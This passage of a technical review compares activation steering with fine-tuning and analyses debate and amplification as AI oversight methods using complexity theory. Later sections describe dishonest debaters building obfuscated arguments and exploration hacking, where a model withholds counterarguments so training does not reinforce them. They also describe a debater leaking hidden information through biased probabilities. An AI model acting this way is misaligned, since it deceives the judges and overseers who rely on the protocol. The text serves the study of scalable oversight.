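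The methods did differ on a harder test, in which Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and used them to predict preference on test questions. For the AxBench concepts, R² was between 0.65 and 0.80 for steering vectors, between −0.56 and 0.74 for LoRA, and between −12.03 and −1.16 for local fine-tuning. A negative R² means the curve predicted worse than a constant would. Xu and colleagues suggest that updates which depend on the input are more sensitive to a change of questions. This fits the algebra, because ΔWh varies with h and Δb does not.

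This comparison warrants caution because each AxBench concept had only eight test questions and the methods acted in different places. The vectors changed the running hidden state directly, while LoRA and local fine-tuning changed a matrix inside the layer.

The formula also leaves out how to find the vector, so two edits with exactly the same form can perform very differently. On the psychopathy task with Gemma, the unsteered model was right 50% of the time. Adding a difference of means raised this only to 53%, while adding a vector trained on example answers raised it to 97%.

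### The position of the edit

Each layer, or block, of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the running hidden state. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares edits to the MLP's input, to its output before it is added to the hidden state, and to the hidden state afterwards, which the paper calls the "post-block" position.

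Take a simple MLP that computes W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a non-linear function applied to each coordinate. Let D be the diagonal matrix of φ's slopes at W₁h. For small changes, the MLP's output changes by approximately

W₂DW₁Δh if we steer its input, and

W₂DΔW₁h + ΔW₂φ(W₁h) if we fine-tune its weights.

Steering can reproduce the first fine-tuning term if Δh satisfies W₁Δh = ΔW₁h. The steering expression has no term corresponding to the second, which comes from the change in W₂, but an edit to the MLP's output can supply that term directly.

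Adding a constant vector v to the MLP's output usually has the same effect as adding it to the hidden state after the block, because x + (MLP(x) + v) equals (x + MLP(x)) + v. (Some models, including Gemma 3, rescale the MLP's output before adding it to x, which breaks the equality.) The position matters more when the edit depends on its input. Adila and colleagues mostly use the edit h → h + BAh, which is more like LoRA applied to a hidden state than like adding a fixed vector. Applied right after the MLP, this edit depends only on the MLP's output, but after the block it depends on the whole hidden state. In a Llama model, they found that the MLP's output was 40–70% as large as the block's. They take this as evidence for editing after the block, but the ratio only compares sizes, and the MLP's share of what fine-tuning changes may differ from it.

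Even post-block steering differs from fine-tuning in what it can express. Adila and colleagues consider a block that computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. When x is a single number, the output has slope 2 for positive x and slope 1 for negative x. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight gives x + αReLU(x), which changes these slopes to 1 + α and 1. Linear post-block steering multiplies the whole output by β, which changes them to 2β and β.

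Fine-tuning can therefore produce slopes of 3 and 1, and steering can produce slopes of 4 and 2, but neither method can produce the other's pair. Computing the absolute value of x, which has slopes 1 and −1, requires both methods, with α = −2 and β = −1. The example restricts fine-tuning to one weight, so training more of the network might remove the difference.

Edits with the same algebraic form can also have different effects at different layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The vector in the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". The vector one layer earlier acted through the MLP and made words that describe a process more likely.

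Adila and colleagues tested their post-block edit on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using six reasoning and reading benchmarks. Its average accuracy differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, although it trained at most 0.04% as many parameters. On Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.2 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA scored 2.2 points below. On Qwen 3 4B, however, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, and the post-block edit scored 0.9 points below.

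The experiments show less clearly whether the position caused the good results. ReFT, an earlier steering method, also edits the running hidden state, yet it did much worse with the same number of trained parameters. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated where to intervene from how. Their constant-vector version is more comparable to LoFiT, which edits attention heads, the separate units within the attention part. On Llama-3.1-8B, the constant vector was 1.7 points behind full fine-tuning and LoFiT was 9.2 behind. On Qwen 3 4B, LoFiT did better, at 2.3 points behind, while the constant vector was 3.4 behind.

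### When a shared formula is informative

Writing two methods in the form h + Δh does not show that they are the same, because any change to a model can be written that way. Δh is the modified model's hidden state at some layer minus the original model's hidden state at that layer for the same input. Adding this difference to the original model's hidden state at every token reproduces the modified model from that layer on. Adila and colleagues use the difference as a theoretical tool and call it the oracle. We could construct it for a prompt, for full retraining or for random damage to the weights.

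Xu and colleagues' formula is narrower, because at a single layer it requires Δh to be an affine function of h. The shift at the midpoint between two inputs must then be the average of their shifts. Steering only the texts that a classifier flags doesn't fit the formula, because the midpoint between a flagged and an unflagged input would need half the vector, and each text gets all of it or none. The formula is still loose, since a full matrix ΔW lets us choose any shifts we like for as many linearly independent inputs as h has coordinates. LoRA and steering differ in the much tighter restrictions they add, which are low rank for LoRA and a constant shift for steering.

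A general formula can still be useful if it helps researchers predict a limit or failure that the methods share, or build a better method. For example, the theorem that an affine edit erases a concept only if Aδ = 0 implies that adding a fixed vector to every input cannot erase the concept.

By this standard, Xu and colleagues' formula explains less than their experiments might suggest. The methods share a loss of utility at high strength, but the formula doesn't imply it. That prediction comes from the added assumption about where hidden states lie, and the more general reasons above would also lead us to expect it.

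They also offer a better method, a training objective called SPLIT. Write L₊ and L₋ for the negative log-probabilities of the two answers. SPLIT minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)).

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which preserves utility. The last term raises preference, L₋ − L₊, until it reaches the margin θ. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ weight the terms.

On AxBench, SPLIT had the highest concept score in all six combinations of model and method, and the best combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency in four. With steering vectors on Gemma, its combined score was 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier objective. With LoRA and local fine-tuning on Gemma, SPLIT scored slightly below that objective. Xu and colleagues describe the improvements as "sometimes incremental".

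These gains support measuring preference and utility separately, but they provide little evidence about the common formula. SPLIT's objective contains only answer probabilities, so someone could have written it without knowing that a steering vector is a bias. The two earlier objectives in the comparison also worked with all three methods. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the link between vectors and weights more directly. Because many behaviours depend on only a few of a model's components, it converts a steering vector into edits to individual components, without further training.

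Adila and colleagues' analysis meets the standard better. They identify functions that neither fine-tuning nor steering can express alone, at least in the restricted setting above. They also predict that steering and weight updates may learn nearly the same change early in training, so that combining them adds little. As predicted, the two shifts were strongly correlated when trained together on Llama-3.2-1B. Forcing the shifts into perpendicular directions raised accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

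But the practical gain is small. This joint method beat every single method in only three of the nine combinations, by at most 0.6 points. On the BoolQ reading benchmark with Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 88.5%, compared with 84.7% for rank-8 LoRA alone. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Adila and colleagues also warn that the derivation linking steering to fine-tuning, which holds for small changes, may fail for large ones.

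## What complexity theory shows about debate and amplification

Debate and amplification are training procedures with different steps, so we cannot compare them by writing both as edits to a hidden state. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate and described the two as approximately equivalent. Its main theoretical reason is that both methods can solve the same class of problems in an idealised setting, which in this report's terms is a claim about reach.

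### Six classes of problems

A problem's complexity class depends on how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length n of the question. The problems here are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. A quantity is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it can grow like 2 raised to a fixed power of n, such as 2ⁿ or 2^(n²).

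- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time.
- NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.
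- R contains every problem that some algorithm solves at all, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class in the list contains the one before it. R is provably larger than NEXP, and EXP than P. Most complexity theorists expect EXP to be larger than PSPACE too, but nobody has proved it.

### The idealised human

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) turns the argument about debate into a general test for alignment methods. He replaces the human with a polynomial-time procedure H and assumes the trained models have unlimited computing power. H can query the models during training, and the time they take to answer does not count toward H's running time.

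A method that trains a model M accesses a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A model is optimal if no other model does better on the method's training objective when H follows that strategy. The strategy can differ from problem to problem. H doesn't need to be able to check the final answer, because the test only requires optimal models to be right.

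A polynomial-time procedure is a crude model of a person. One commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that he could solve small instances of a very hard logic problem but could not multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### How debate reaches PSPACE

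Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time procedure H. If H answers the question q alone, it can solve the problems in P. If a debater, Alice, first offers a statement x and H checks it, the two can solve the problems in NP, because x can be the proof. Now let a second debater, Bob, reply with a statement y. Alice can win if there is some x such that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses. In symbols, this is

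∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀.

The order of the statements matters. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and consider ∃x ∀y (x = y). Alice chooses first, Bob picks the other number, and Alice loses, so the formula is false. In ∀y ∃x (x = y), Bob chooses first and Alice copies him, so the formula is true.

A textbook theorem lets us rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a quantified Boolean formula. The debaters take turns choosing values for its variables, making polynomially many statements in total, and the judge inserts their choices and evaluates the result in polynomial time. If both debaters play optimally, Alice, who argues that the formula is true, wins exactly when it is true. This is how Irving and colleagues prove that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

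The paper also describes a debate about a long computation, which makes the theorem more intuitive. Suppose a computation takes 2ᵏ steps but needs little memory. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the memory at the middle of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. For a computation of about a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. The method works because the memory is small enough for Alice to write out in full.

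*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, points out that debate in this form cannot go beyond PSPACE. A computer can work out who wins by following one line of play to its end, backing up, and trying the next. This takes a very long time, but the computer only has to remember the current line, which has polynomial length. In *Complexity Theory*, Obiedkov (2025) uses this kind of search to explain why a family of branching computations stays within PSPACE.

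### How amplification reaches PSPACE

In the version that Hubinger calls imitative amplification, the model M learns to predict H(q, M), the answer that the human would give to question q with M's help. An optimal model satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M)

for every question q. Hubinger distinguishes two forms of HCH, the idealised tree of humans consulting humans. In weak HCH, questions and answers are ordinary text, and because the human works in polynomial time, they have polynomial length. Strong HCH also allows references to longer texts.

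The proof for weak HCH uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Take any problem in PSPACE and a Turing machine that solves it with polynomial memory. The human follows two rules:

1. Given the original question, ask M what the machine will answer from its starting position, and repeat M's reply.
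2. Given the machine's state, its tape and the position of its head, carry out one step. If the machine stops, report its answer. Otherwise, ask M about the new position and repeat M's reply.

Copying the tape takes most of the human's time, and the tape has polynomial length, so the human stays within polynomial time. We can show by induction that an optimal M is correct. When the machine is about to stop, the human sees the answer directly. If M is right about every position i steps from stopping, it's also right about every position i + 1 steps from stopping, because the human carries out one step and uses M's answer for the rest.

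### Adding eight numbers

To see how the procedures differ, suppose the question is the total of 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8, and the human can only read one number or add two. In amplification, the human splits the list in half, asks for the total of each half and adds the replies. The humans who receive those subquestions do the same. The pairs add to 8, 9, 10 and 9, the halves to 17 and 19, and the whole list to 36. The tree of questions has 15 nodes: eight single numbers, four pairs, two halves and the total.

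Suppose Alice falsely claims in a debate that the total is 37. She must support every claim with two smaller claims that add up to it, so if a claim is false, at least one of the two supporting it is also false.

| Step | Alice's claim | Her supporting claims | Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All eight numbers add to 37 | 17 and 20 | The second half adds to 20 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 1 and 8 add to 20 | 10 and 10 | The last pair adds to 10 |
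| 3 | 1 and 8 add to 10 | 1 and 9 | The last number is 9 |

The judge sees that the last number is 8 and declares Bob the winner. For 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, the amplification tree would have about two million nodes, but the debate would take 20 steps. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes in a very large range.

Both methods can find the total, but they do it differently. Amplification needs every node to be correct, since an error in any of them can spoil the total. Debate checks only one branch, but it relies on Bob to know which of Alice's claims is false, which can require a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original debate result assumes an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps. Debate can also fail when an argument is so large that neither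 debater can locate its flaw, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The two methods differ in which problems they can solve in a few steps. Suppose the human wants the best of eight holiday destinations and can compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one, so two statements are enough. Amplification needs three levels of comparisons. Irving and colleagues give this as a reason to think shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification.

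The same difference appears in the complexity classes. A polynomial-time human can ask only polynomially many subquestions, so an amplification tree of fixed depth has only polynomially many nodes. A single polynomial-time procedure could do the work of the whole tree, so amplification of fixed depth stays within P. Debate can solve problems in NP with a single statement. According to Irving and colleagues, amplification no longer has this disadvantage if the part of the system that asks subquestions is trained adversarially to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

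### Why amplification moved to EXP

Irving and colleagues connected debate and amplification through PSPACE, which is both the class of problems that adversarial games of polynomial length can settle and the class that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. They still called the equivalence "far from exact", partly because debate gives feedback on a whole game and amplification gives it at each step. Hubinger's first list of methods by complexity class also put debate and weak-HCH amplification in PSPACE.

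But Hubinger showed only that each method reaches at least a certain complexity class, and a better proof could raise that lower bound. This had already happened to recursive reward modelling, in which a model helps humans evaluate the behaviour of the model in training. The paper that proposed it proved only that it reaches NP, and Hubinger raised this to PSPACE in his first post.

In a follow-up on 22 July 2020, Hubinger proved that amplification with weak HCH reaches EXP. The earlier strategy fails for EXP because a machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, which the human cannot copy. In the new strategy, the human never handles the whole tape. Instead, the questions ask for small facts, such as:

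- What state is the machine in at time i, and what symbol is under its head?
- What symbol is j cells away from the head at time i?

The human answers each question by asking M for a few facts about time i − 1 and applying the machine's rules. At time 0, the answer follows from the starting position. To solve the original problem, the human computes a time by which the machine must have stopped and asks for its state at that time. The numbers i and j may be exponentially large, but they are short to write down, just as a trillion takes 13 digits.

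The proof was not hard to come up with. A commenter on the first post sketched nearly the same strategy, and Hubinger replied that he was already working on a version of it. The underlying idea is much older. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer simulated an exponential-time machine by working backwards through its computation one cell at a time.

### Depth, branching and message length

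Chandra and colleagues studied machines that can split into several copies at any step. The copies work independently and return "accept" or "reject" to their parent, which combines the answers and passes the result up. This structure closely resembles HCH. Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if every line of descent has polynomial length. If the lines can be any length but each copy has only polynomial memory, the machines solve exactly the problems in EXP.

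In HCH, the length of a line of descent is the depth of the recursion, and a copy's memory roughly corresponds to the length of the messages. To check the argument for HCH directly, we assume that the length of every message is polynomial in the length of the original question and that every chain of subquestions eventually ends.

| Depth | Subquestions per human | Class | Why it goes no further |
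| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polynomial | Several | PSPACE | A computer can explore the tree branch by branch and remember only the current line of humans. |
| Unlimited | One | PSPACE | A computer can work back along the chain, recomputing each question from the start when needed. |
| Unlimited | Several | EXP | A computer can list every possible question and fill in the answers in repeated passes. |

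With polynomial depth, the human can evaluate one of the quantified formulas from the debate proof by asking, at each level, about both values of the next variable. For ∃, the answer is "yes" if either reply is "yes". For ∀, both replies must be "yes". The recursion has one level per variable and examines the whole tree of possible debates, while a debate follows only one path through that tree.

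The table's last row gives EXP because there are only exponentially many questions of polynomial length. Each pass through the list answers at least one new question until none are left, so exponentially many passes are enough. This argument would fail if the questions could grow without limit.

Hubinger's first proof already used recursion that could be exponentially deep, because the human passed on the computation one step at a time. But each human asked only one subquestion, and a single chain of subquestions cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. In the follow-up, the recursion was equally deep, but each human asked several subquestions.

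Amplification gets this unlimited depth from the definition of "accesses". An optimal model satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) however deep the tree is, and the definition does not count the training needed to produce such a model. If training starts with an unaided human and each round adds one level, exponential depth takes exponentially many rounds. A debate, by contrast, must fit in a transcript of polynomial length.

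If we limit amplification to polynomial depth as well, both methods reach exactly PSPACE. We could also let debates run for exponentially many short statements and have the judge read only the last few when a debater objects. Debate could then reach EXP too, by the results of Chandra and colleagues. The gap between debate and weak HCH therefore comes from the different limits on their depth.

These proofs show little about how a person would actually use amplification. A commenter on Hubinger's post found them less convincing than the original proof for debate, because he did not expect the methods to work by simulating Turing machines. The original debate proof relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is how debate is supposed to work in practice.

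### The updated list

After the follow-up, Hubinger's list looked like this:

| Class | Methods shown to reach it |
| --- | --- |
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an unaided human, so a perfect copy solves only what the human can. In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude, and another produces arguments to change that prediction. Training is complete when no argument can change it. In Hubinger's construction, the human accepts only arguments they can check in one step, given the model's predictions about smaller questions. These questions are about times and tape cells, as in the EXP proof for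 weak HCH.

Cross-examination addresses a weakness in debates about computations whose memory is too large to describe to the judge. In these debates, a dishonest debater can describe the halfway point vaguely, then interpret that description to fit whichever half the opponent challenges, even if no single interpretation fits both halves.

Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it cannot adapt its answers to the current dispute. If copies of the dishonest debater answer consistently, that debater has in effect committed to every detail of the computation, and the honest one can find the faulty step. If they answer inconsistently, the honest debater can ask the same question several times and show the judge the contradiction.

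Their example is a debate about the number of primes up to 20. The dishonest debater says there are nine, when there are eight, and supports this by claiming that five are at most 10 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but 5 already belongs to the lower range. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to choose a definition, and either choice exposes an error.

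Strong HCH instead avoids the limit on message length by letting questions and answers contain pointers, which are references to texts of any length that can themselves contain pointers. The human can store the machine's tape as a chain of linked pieces and look only at the symbol under the head. Each step then takes the same small effort however long the tape is, so the human can simulate any machine that eventually stops. Market making also reaches R when it uses pointers.

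The two forms of amplification provably differ in which problems they can solve, because R is larger than EXP and weak HCH cannot go beyond EXP under the assumptions above. The gap between plain debate and weak HCH is less certain, since it would disappear if PSPACE and EXP are equal. Any claim that amplification is or isn't equivalent to debate therefore needs to specify the version of each.

### Matching objectives

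The same posts contain better evidence that some of the methods are related. For approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, Hubinger showed that the human can make each method train the model towards the same optimum as imitative amplification, rather than constructing a separate simulation of a Turing machine for each.

Imitative amplification trains M with the loss

−log(probability that M gives to the answer H(q, M))

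averaged over questions. If the human always gives the same answer to the same question, the loss is lowest when M gives that answer with certainty.

In approval-based amplification, the human scores M's answers, again with M's help. Suppose the human works out H(q, M) first and then scores M's answer by how close it is, with

score = −distance(M(q), H(q, M)).

M gets the highest possible score, zero, only when M(q) = H(q, M). The human has to compute the distance in polynomial time, which is possible because both answers have polynomial length.

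Recursive reward modelling adds a reward model that learns to predict the human's scores, and M trains to get a high predicted score. If each task consists of a single answer and the reward model is perfect, M is again training on the human's scores, and the human can use the same scoring rule. (Hubinger's formula leaves out the minus sign, but without it training would push M away from the human's answer.)

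This argument holds whichever class imitative amplification reaches. When the follow-up raised imitative amplification from PSPACE to EXP, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling rose to EXP too. Hubinger only had to check that the new questions and answers were still short enough. Debate had been in the same class as all three, but no such argument connected it to them, and it stayed in PSPACE.

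The scoring rule shares only its optimum with the loss of imitative amplification, though Hubinger writes that it reproduces that loss precisely. Suppose the distance is 0 for a matching answer and 1 for any other, and M gives the matching answer 80% of the time. The average distance is 0.2, while the imitation loss is about 0.22. Models partway through training may therefore learn differently under the two objectives.

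Even the optimum can differ if the human is inconsistent. Suppose the human answers the same question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The best model under the imitation loss also says "yes" 70% of the time, but the best model under the distance score always says "yes", because that matches the human most often.

The reduction also works in only one direction. It shows that approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling can do what imitative amplification does if the human uses a particular scoring rule. If the human scores answers differently, or the task involves a long series of actions, these methods may produce a model that imitative amplification would not.

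## Which assumptions the debate and amplification result depends on

The complexity results assume that the human is a fast procedure that never makes mistakes, and that training has somehow produced models that play optimally. Real training meets none of these conditions. Dropping them one at a time shows which ones hide differences between debate and amplification, and which affect both methods in the same way.

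### Human judgement as a black box

Debate reaches PSPACE by having two debaters compete. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, an interactive proof reaches the same class with a single prover, an untrusted system with unlimited computing power. A polynomial-time verifier questions the prover and picks some of the questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them. Reaching PSPACE therefore does not in itself require a second debater.

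The proof rewrites logic as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is correct when x and y are 0 or 1 and is also defined for other numbers. A simpler protocol, for counting the cases in which a formula is true, shows why that helps.

"x or y" is true in three of its four cases. Suppose the prover claims that it is true in all four. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a function of x. The correct function is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add to 3. To defend its claim, the prover has to give another function, such as 2x + 1, whose values add to 4. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, where the prover's function gives 11. Evaluating the formula at x = 5 gives 5 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1, a total of 6, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false function rarely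 passes this check at a random number.

Now suppose x specifies one of two drafts of a contract, numbered 0 and 1, and part of the formula is a lawyer's opinion on whether that draft is fair. The lawyer can assess drafts 0 and 1, but there is no draft 5, so the verifier cannot finish the check.

Complexity theorists would model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without revealing how. A theorem relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate that IP = PSPACE does not relativise. The debate theorem does, because the debaters only choose 0 or 1 for each variable, so the judge can evaluate the final formula by asking the human ordinary questions.

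In 2025, Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, argued that theorems about debate need to relativise. We can ask people questions, but we cannot write out their judgement as a formula and evaluate it at 5. This rule of thumb matters less when the verifier is a program we can inspect, and a theorem that relativises may still be useless for other reasons. But it shows that two methods with the same complexity class may not be equally useful, since only one of these two works with a human judge.

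Amplification also passes this test. In the proofs for weak HCH, the human carries out one step of a computation and delegates the rest. If that step consults the oracle, the human can consult it too, provided the question is short enough to read. Treating human judgement as a black box therefore distinguishes debate and amplification from single-prover proofs, but it doesn't distinguish the two methods from each other.

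### Flaws that neither debater can find

The debate theorem also assumes that the honest debater can find any flaw in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report experiments with human debaters and judges in which this often failed. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the error.

A fast test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater who claims that the product is prime can divide the possible factors, up to its square root, into 1,000 ranges and claim that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater would have to factor the number to know which one to challenge, and a random challenge is right one time in 1,000.

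Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might be able to explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they also give a general recipe, in which a dishonest debater defends a false statement F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and claiming both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. Each claim can be split in the same way, always leaving exactly one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the honest debater can only object that each has a small chance of being wrong.

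A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees nearly the same thing, a complicated argument that one side is confident in and the other insists has an error somewhere. Honest arguments could also be long in the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied. Two had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out.

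Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the algorithm checking the proof may use randomness. Debaters could handle such problems by writing out the whole proof for a checker, so the back-and-forth of debate would not let them handle any more problems.

They believe the problem could also be an important limitation for amplification. A reply under their post suggests that the human might break a question into subquestions the model cannot answer, and nobody could tell the resulting tree from a good one without expanding all of it. There is less evidence for this in amplification than in debate, where the failure showed up in experiments.

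The failure would also arise differently in the two methods. A dishonest debater gains by searching for an argument with a hidden flaw. In imitative amplification, the human chooses the subquestions and has nothing to gain from a bad choice, so the flaw would come from the human misjudging what the model can answer. But there is also no opponent with a reason to look for it.

### Two repairs for debate

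Doubly-efficient debate doesn't use recursion. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step that looks wrong, and the judge checks that step. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), if a computation needs T human judgements to check in full, the debate needs only a constant number. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even if the opponent uses far more. Obfuscation no longer helps, because every step is written out. However, the honest debater has to write out an argument that a human could check in full, which may be extremely long.

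*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) brings back recursion and changes the second debater's role. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward grows with the size of his error, but only if she has the direction right.

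Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

The paper proves two guarantees. First, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly, and makes a stable argument (defined below), her expected payoff is at least (1 − ε)/n against any Bob, where n is the length of the question and ε is a small tolerance. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to at most her accuracy divided by n, plus a small error. A developer could therefore tell from Alice's payoff whether training had worked.

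Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with q × 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims per claim. For ten subclaims, that expression is about ten million, so each claim can have only a few.

An argument is stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, for some ρ below 1. The main theorem uses ρ = ½. Suppose a conclusion needs two subclaims, both true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. The conclusion's probability drops by about 2 percentage points, twice the change in each subclaim, so the argument is unstable. If the conclusion instead needs any two of three subclaims, all true, the same estimates lower its probability by 0.03 percentage points.

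The halving procedure behind the original debate proof is unstable by this test, since a computation is correct only if both halves are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. If developers use voting to make arguments stable, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. Without voting, instability reduces usefulness but not safety, because Bob can still defeat a false argument.

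Neither repair transfers directly to amplification, because both change the rules of a contest. A human in amplification could ask the model for probabilities, but there would be no opponent with a reason to expose bad ones.

### Humans who make mistakes

In the example of adding eight numbers, amplification used a tree of 15 small tasks, and debate followed a single branch to one number. If a human gets each task wrong 1% of the time, at random, and any mistake makes the total wrong, amplification gets the total right 86% of the time. A debate between perfect debaters ends correctly 99% of the time, because the judge checks only one number. With a million numbers, the tree would contain about 20,000 mistakes, but the debate would still be right 99% of the time.

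Random mistakes are fairly easy to repair. If three people do each of the 15 tasks and the majority answer is used, the total is right 99.6% of the time.

A fixed blind spot differs from a random slip because asking again does not help and a dishonest debater can steer towards it. In the earlier example with eight holiday destinations, suppose the judge ranks them correctly except for preferring the worst to the best. In a debate, Alice names the best destination, Bob names the worst, and Bob wins every time. In amplification, the human compares destinations in a knockout tournament, where the worst meets the best only if they are drawn together in the first round, which happens one time in seven. So a single debated branch is less vulnerable to random slips, but a delegation tree can be safer when the judge has rare blind spots that an opponent would exploit.

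*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read as the smallest number of bits needed to decide it correctly. Reading less gives the judge fewer chances to make a random mistake, but it doesn't correct the judge's blind spots.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of doubly-efficient debate for humans who answer inconsistently. One debater reports the probability of each step's result. If the other objects, the judge repeats the query to the human many times and compares the results with the reported probability.

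The number of repeats is independent of the computation's length and grows with the square of a constant K, which limits how much a small change in the human's answers can alter the final result. Even with K = 1, the formula requires tens of millions of repeats. The guarantee also treats the human's average answer as the truth, so it does not protect against systematic error.

### Training towards a fixed point or an equilibrium

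Imitative amplification trains a model M to answer each question q as a human H would with M's help, so that M(q) = H(q, M). A model that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of the training process. Debate trains two players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, until neither can do better by changing its own strategy.

A model can satisfy the fixed-point equation and still give wrong answers. Suppose the human answers "What is 6 × 7?" by asking the model for 7 × 6, and vice versa. Any model that gives the same answer to both questions satisfies the equation, even if that answer is 50 instead of 42. The proofs rule this out by requiring every chain of subquestions to end in one that the human answers directly. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if the circle fits within the transcript.

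A different problem with zero-sum games is that training may never settle. Suppose the payoff is xy, and one player chooses x to raise it while the other chooses y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take small steps in the direction that helps them, they circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, they are about 64% further from it after 100 steps than when they started. In imitation, the target also changes during training, because H's answers depend on M. But if every question breaks down into simpler ones, correct answers to the simplest questions give the model a sound basis for learning to answer the next.

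Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a developer would have to defend several claims, including that training reaches an approximate equilibrium. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. They suggest checking for this by continuing to train one debater, Bob, while the other, Alice, stays fixed. If Alice's reward falls significantly, Bob had better replies that he was not using. Imitation relies less on exploration, because the human's answer shows the model what to produce.

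Imitation also constrains the models more than a game does, because at the optimum it fixes the whole answer, while a game fixes only the result and many arguments may win. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can reveal information unrelated to the question by slightly biasing the probabilities it reports, without losing the debate. The total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So even when the verdict is correct, the judge may have seen more than was needed to reach it.

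### Analogies or literal claims

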